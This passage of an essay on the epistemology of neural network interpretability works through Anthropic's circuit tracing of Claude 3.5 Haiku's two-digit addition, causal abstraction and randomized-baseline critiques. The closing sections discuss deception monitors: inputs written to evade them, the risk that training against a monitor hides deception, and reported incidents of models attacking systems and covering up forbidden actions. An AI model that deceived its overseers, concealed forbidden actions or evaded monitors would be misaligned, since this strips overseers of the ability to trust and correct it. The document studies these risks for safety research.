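Philosophers have a more basic dispute about whether such networks represent planetary systems at all. On the similarity view, a model must be sufficiently similar to its target to represent it. A network that manipulates long lists of numbers doesn't look much like a solar system, and if it doesn't represent one, it is hard to see how we could learn about planets from it.

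Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, rejects this argument. She compares machine-learning models to toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard, which also bears little resemblance to a real city. Following the philosopher James Nguyen, she suggests that a model can represent its target if there is a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colors looks less like him than an ordinary one, but somebody who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it. For a neural network, an explanation method first turns the internal numbers into features people can understand, and a key then connects those features to the world.

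This works well for the Keplerian network. The researchers found weighted sums that give the length, width and direction of the ellipse, and these translate directly into claims about the planet's path. Those claims can be true even if the network doesn't resemble the planet.

Forces are harder to extract. A physicist can derive the planet's acceleration, as Newton did, from an ellipse with the sun at one focus and the planet's timing along it. So there is a key that gets correct forces out of the Keplerian network. But the same key would get them out of a plain list of the planet's positions, because the key supplies the physics. If we allow keys like this, almost any accurate predictor of orbits represents gravity, and there is little point in asking what b has learned. It would be useful to restrict keys by how much they have to add. For the network with two positions, the key adds very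 little, since a weighted sum already gives the force.

Sullivan suggests that readers who prefer the similarity view set representation aside and ask whether the model's idealizations fail, for example by distorting a difference-maker. She leaves open what exactly counts as failure. In the orbit case, it depends on the task, because leaving out forces doesn't harm a forecast of an undisturbed orbit but makes a forecast wrong after a collision.

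Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists rarely use networks the way Sullivan describes. People who work with Schelling's board reason about what the coins stand for, whereas people who apply a standard network mostly accept its output without interpreting its parts. In Kieval's view, methods for looking inside a network don't solve this problem, because they are meant to explain the model and may not give people anything they can use to reason about the target.

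Kieval thinks a network can still represent its target if its builders choose the design for theoretical reasons. Such a choice gives them some justification, which later evidence can overturn, for believing that the network has learned real structure. One such choice is to limit a network to two past positions because Newton's law needs only two. Choosing a design this way requires knowing a good deal about the phenomenon beforehand, and Klein and colleagues had no comparable theory of islets to guide their design.

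## Addition inside a language model

Researchers know far less about islets than about planets, but they understand two-digit addition completely. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and every answer is known. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used such sums to study the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024. A language model predicts how a text continues, and Haiku continues "36+59=" with 95. Here b is Haiku and w is arithmetic.

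How Haiku gets 95, how it describes getting 95, and why 95 is correct are separate matters, and each needs its own evidence.

### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that Haiku calculates the size of a sum and its last digit in parallel. When it adds 36 and 59, some of its internal units respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and together they activate units for a total of about 92. Others respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and activate units for a total ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision, and the paths combine in the last layers to give 95.

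The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like a memorized addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why Haiku needs such a step. A unit adds up what it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Write h(x, y) for the amount by which the numbers x and y put the unit above its threshold. Since each number contributes separately,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

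Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is positive. A unit for "the sum is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for those pairs are both positive. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them is also positive, and the unit is wrongly active for that pair. No single unit can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The network first needs units for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

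To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of selected units while Haiku computed the sum. Reversing the units for a last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the units for "about 92" mostly intact. Reversing the units for rough size did the opposite. When they reversed the 6-and-9 lookup, Haiku's answers spread over a range of 5.

Suppressing "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

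### The schoolbook answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also traced how Haiku produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same units as before. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to describe sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them in some other way.

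Haiku's reply is wrong as an explanation of b, so a researcher studying Haiku can't rely on it. It does correctly explain why the answer is 95, because 36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15, so a pupil can safely use it to learn addition. The maps of the COVID-19 networks had the opposite fault.

Arithmetic also justifies Haiku's own method. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being added, and different whole numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. So if the estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit. For an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. This is a proof about arithmetic, so it requires no experiment, unlike a claim about scarring or training, and it would be just as valid if Haiku used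 a different method.

The answer 98 doesn't settle which method Haiku uses, because column addition with a 9 in place of the 6 gives the same result, 39 + 59 = 98. Picking the number nearest to 92 that ends in 8 would have given 88 instead. Ameisen and colleagues think that other units for size preserved the 9 in the tens place, so "about 92 and ends in 5" simplifies what they found. The evidence against column addition comes from inside the network. Column addition has no step that estimates the total as about 92, and it can't finish the tens until the ones have supplied the carry.

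### Building the replacement model

The account of the two paths describes Haiku only indirectly, because Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths in a replacement model, a stand-in for Haiku that is easier to interpret. They then tested the result on Haiku itself.

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position. An MLP consists of artificial neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

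The researchers therefore trained a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. (A feature in this sense is part of the stand-in, not an entry on a loan application.) Training made the following sum as small as possible:

(squared error in the MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given text, and a larger λ keeps more of them inactive. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. People then labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

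This first idealization treats what the MLPs do as a sum of separate, readable pieces. By a normalized measure of error, the features missed 21.7% of what the MLPs did in Haiku and 11.5% in a smaller research model with 18 layers. When features replaced every MLP in the smaller model, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text.

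Replacing MLPs with features is harmless for the model-model question if changing a feature affects b as the stand-in predicts. Ameisen and colleagues compared the strength of the link between two features in the stand-in with the effect of switching off the first one in the real network, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers, so a claim about a short step such as "6 and 9 give 5" is safer than one about a long chain.

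Some distortions matter only for certain questions. In one version of the stand-in, which had separate features for each layer, the features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another from layer to layer. The main version let a feature write to all later layers, which shortened the explanation but hid this reinforcement. That is acceptable when studying whether Denmark contributed to an answer, but not when studying how the signal grew.

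Researchers may eventually need no new features. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the company Goodfire found that ordinary neurons are more readable than people had assumed. In the networks it studied, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%.

### Errors and frozen attention

To study one text, the researchers calculated the difference between the MLPs' real outputs and the features' outputs, and added it to the stand-in as a constant. With these error terms and the rest of the network held fixed, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original model on that text.

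The stand-in's agreement with the model is no evidence that its features are right, because the error terms make up any difference. If somebody guesses that 36 + 59 is 90, we can get the right answer by adding an error of 5. The error terms have no inputs, so we can't use the stand-in to find out what produced them. This matters little when they have little influence on the output. In a representative explanation of the smaller model, features or input tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important steps, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the text. The rest came from error terms.

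Error terms can also hide everything of interest. When someone used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask for malware, Haiku refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal.

The attention parts have no stand-in. The researchers recorded how much each position took from every other position and held these amounts fixed. They did the same with the numbers that rescale the signals between layers. The input to a feature t then becomes a simple sum over the earlier features s, the original tokens and the error terms:

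input to t = Σ (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Holding attention fixed is harmless when we want to know what Haiku does with the information it has gathered, but it leaves out why Haiku attended where it did. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The stand-in shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits the important fact that attention picked out "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the stand-in traced the answer B to the letter B next to 1945, but it did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

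The researchers also kept attention fixed during the interventions on the sum, so those interventions can't show whether freezing attention was safe there. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests of the addition paths somewhat easier to pass. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a way to break attention into readable steps as well.

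The stand-in also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, we may need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. The stand-in leaves those out, so the researchers have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add.

Even then, a single explanation is too large to read, so the researchers removed the least influential parts. This typically left a tenth of the features and lost a fifth of the explained behavior. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and say their published examples are successes and cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

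Addition was also an unusually favorable case. The researchers had first relied on example texts alone and mistaken the 6-and-9 lookup for a feature meaning "the sum ends in 5", a label that would have merged two steps into one. They could correct it because they could plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums. A feature related to refusals has no such complete list of cases.

### An exact standard for simplifying a network

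Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an exact standard for such simplifications, called causal abstraction. Each variable in the simple model e corresponds to some part of the network b. If we set a variable in e and set the corresponding part of b to the matching value, e and b must give the same output. This must hold for every such intervention and when nobody intervenes.

A common test is the interchange intervention. We run b on one problem, record the state of the part we are testing, and copy that state into b as it runs on another problem. We do the same with the corresponding variable in e and compare the outputs.

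A made-up network can show what this adds to comparing answers. To add two numbers from 0 to 99, it calculates two things:

- the size, by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 5 and adding the results
- the last digit of the sum, from the last digits of the two numbers

The network then outputs the number with this last digit that is nearest to the estimated size, or the higher one if two are equally near. Rounding shifts each number by at most 2, so the estimated size is off by at most 4 and the network is always right.

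Let e be column addition. It gives the same answer as the network for all 10,000 sums, so it passes Sullivan's map rule. To do an interchange, we copy the last digit from 34 + 55 into 31 + 52.

| Problem | Network | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| 31 + 52 | 83 | 83 |
| 34 + 55 | 89 | 89 |
| 31 + 52, with the last digit from 34 + 55 | 79 | 89 |

The network estimates the size of 31 + 52 as 30 + 50 = 80. If an interchange sets the last digit to 9, the network gives 79, the number ending in 9 that is nearest to 80. Column addition keeps the 8 in the tens place and gives 89. Column addition is therefore not a causal abstraction of this network, at least if its last digit corresponds to the network's last digit. Over all pairs of problems, column addition and the network agree on 71% of such interchanges, so a wrong explanation can still score fairly well.

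The description "It combines a rough size with a last digit" passes every interchange of these two variables. It can leave out whether the network gets the last digit from a table or by counting, because the method doesn't change what happens when we replace the digit. This is Strevens's rule applied to b, with a test for which details make no difference. Somebody who wants to know how the network finds the last digit needs a more detailed e.

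The same kind of test could check Haiku's reply about carrying. If some part of Haiku holds the carry, then copying that part's activity from 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry, into 36 + 59 should make Haiku answer 85 instead of 95.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a citation. Haiku correctly predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the 6-and-9 lookup was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the lookup for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead, as we would expect if the lookup determines the last digit.

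### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, to show how easily this produces false findings.

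*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Feature attributions, readable features and causal abstraction can all produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Such networks have no learned mechanism to explain.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomized copies of the network. If an explanation scores T on the real network, we count how many of B randomized copies get a score of at least T, and calculate

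p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read something from a network's internal numbers. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the copies, but only in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places did better in the last layers of another language model, Pythia, than in its randomized copies.

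These probes correctly detected that the information is present. But much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so its presence doesn't show that the network computed it. It would also help to compare the weighted sums that recovered forces and ellipses from the orbit networks with results from random layers.

This criticism applies less to the addition paths. A randomized Haiku can't add, so it would have no correct answer to trace or change from 95 to 98. But a feature labeled "ends in 6" could easily appear in a random network, because the token contains the 6.

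Randomized copies don't help when several explanations fit the real network equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we switch B off, the output is still always right, so "A does it" seems to be a complete explanation. "B does it" passes the same test. We can't choose the simpler explanation, because the two are equally simple.

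More interventions help in this case. If the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation "B does it" can't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out "A does it" in the same way, leaving only an explanation with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, along with the uncertainty, instead of picking one.

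Causal abstraction also has this problem. Researchers have to choose which part of b corresponds to each variable in e, and if any combination of units can count as a part, however complicated, even a random network can score well. The exact standard is therefore informative only if there are limits on how the parts can be chosen.

### Whose explanation is inside the network

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On this view, the paths for size and last digit existed in Haiku before anybody looked for them, and an explanation is faithful if it matches them.

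They have also proposed criteria, such as simplicity, for choosing among explanations that fit equally well. The example with A and B shows that these criteria aren't always enough to pick one. There is still something to extract, because the network contains two sufficient paths and an explanation that names both is correct.

"The network contains an explanation" could mean that its parts explain its output, or that it has learned an explanation of the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this kind of research as explaining models, so their argument concerns the model-model question. It does not follow from their argument that a network that predicts well must contain a correct account of w.

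For addition, the slide does no harm because the procedure inside Haiku is provably a valid way to add. The citation is different because the publisher's schedule determines the year. "Add the volume number to 1959" explains Haiku's prediction well, and it matches the journal's habit of publishing one volume a year. But if the publisher had skipped a year, the same calculation would have given the wrong date, and nothing inside Haiku would have revealed the error.

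### From complete explanations to safety tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed what it wants explanations for. It used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

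One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. People who check a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore miss more. Haiku's reply about carrying the 1 is a harmless example of a written account that doesn't match the calculation. Lindsey also mentions that people have had to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

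The new purpose changes which omissions are acceptable. One well-tested example is enough to show that a language model can add by combining size and last digit, even though the method fails on three-quarters of other texts. A monitor for dangerous behavior has to work on texts nobody selected, including those written to evade it. Failing on the scrambled request for malware was tolerable in a study of mechanisms, but the same gap would make a monitor easy to get around.

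A monitor can leave out most of the mechanism, because it may only need to detect that a model is planning to deceive somebody, without tracing how the plan arose. But an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular system needs the causes of that one decision, much as a refused applicant needs the actual reason for the refusal.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. Such tools now support some of the company's monitoring, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation is another e, and it can be as fluent and as wrong about b as the schoolbook method was. Researchers can check it the same way as the addition paths, by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

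That check is especially important if developers use the monitor during training. A monitor that responds to something that usually accompanies deception but doesn't cause it may work well as long as the developers only observe the model. If they train the model until the monitor stops responding, they may remove that sign and leave the deception in place.
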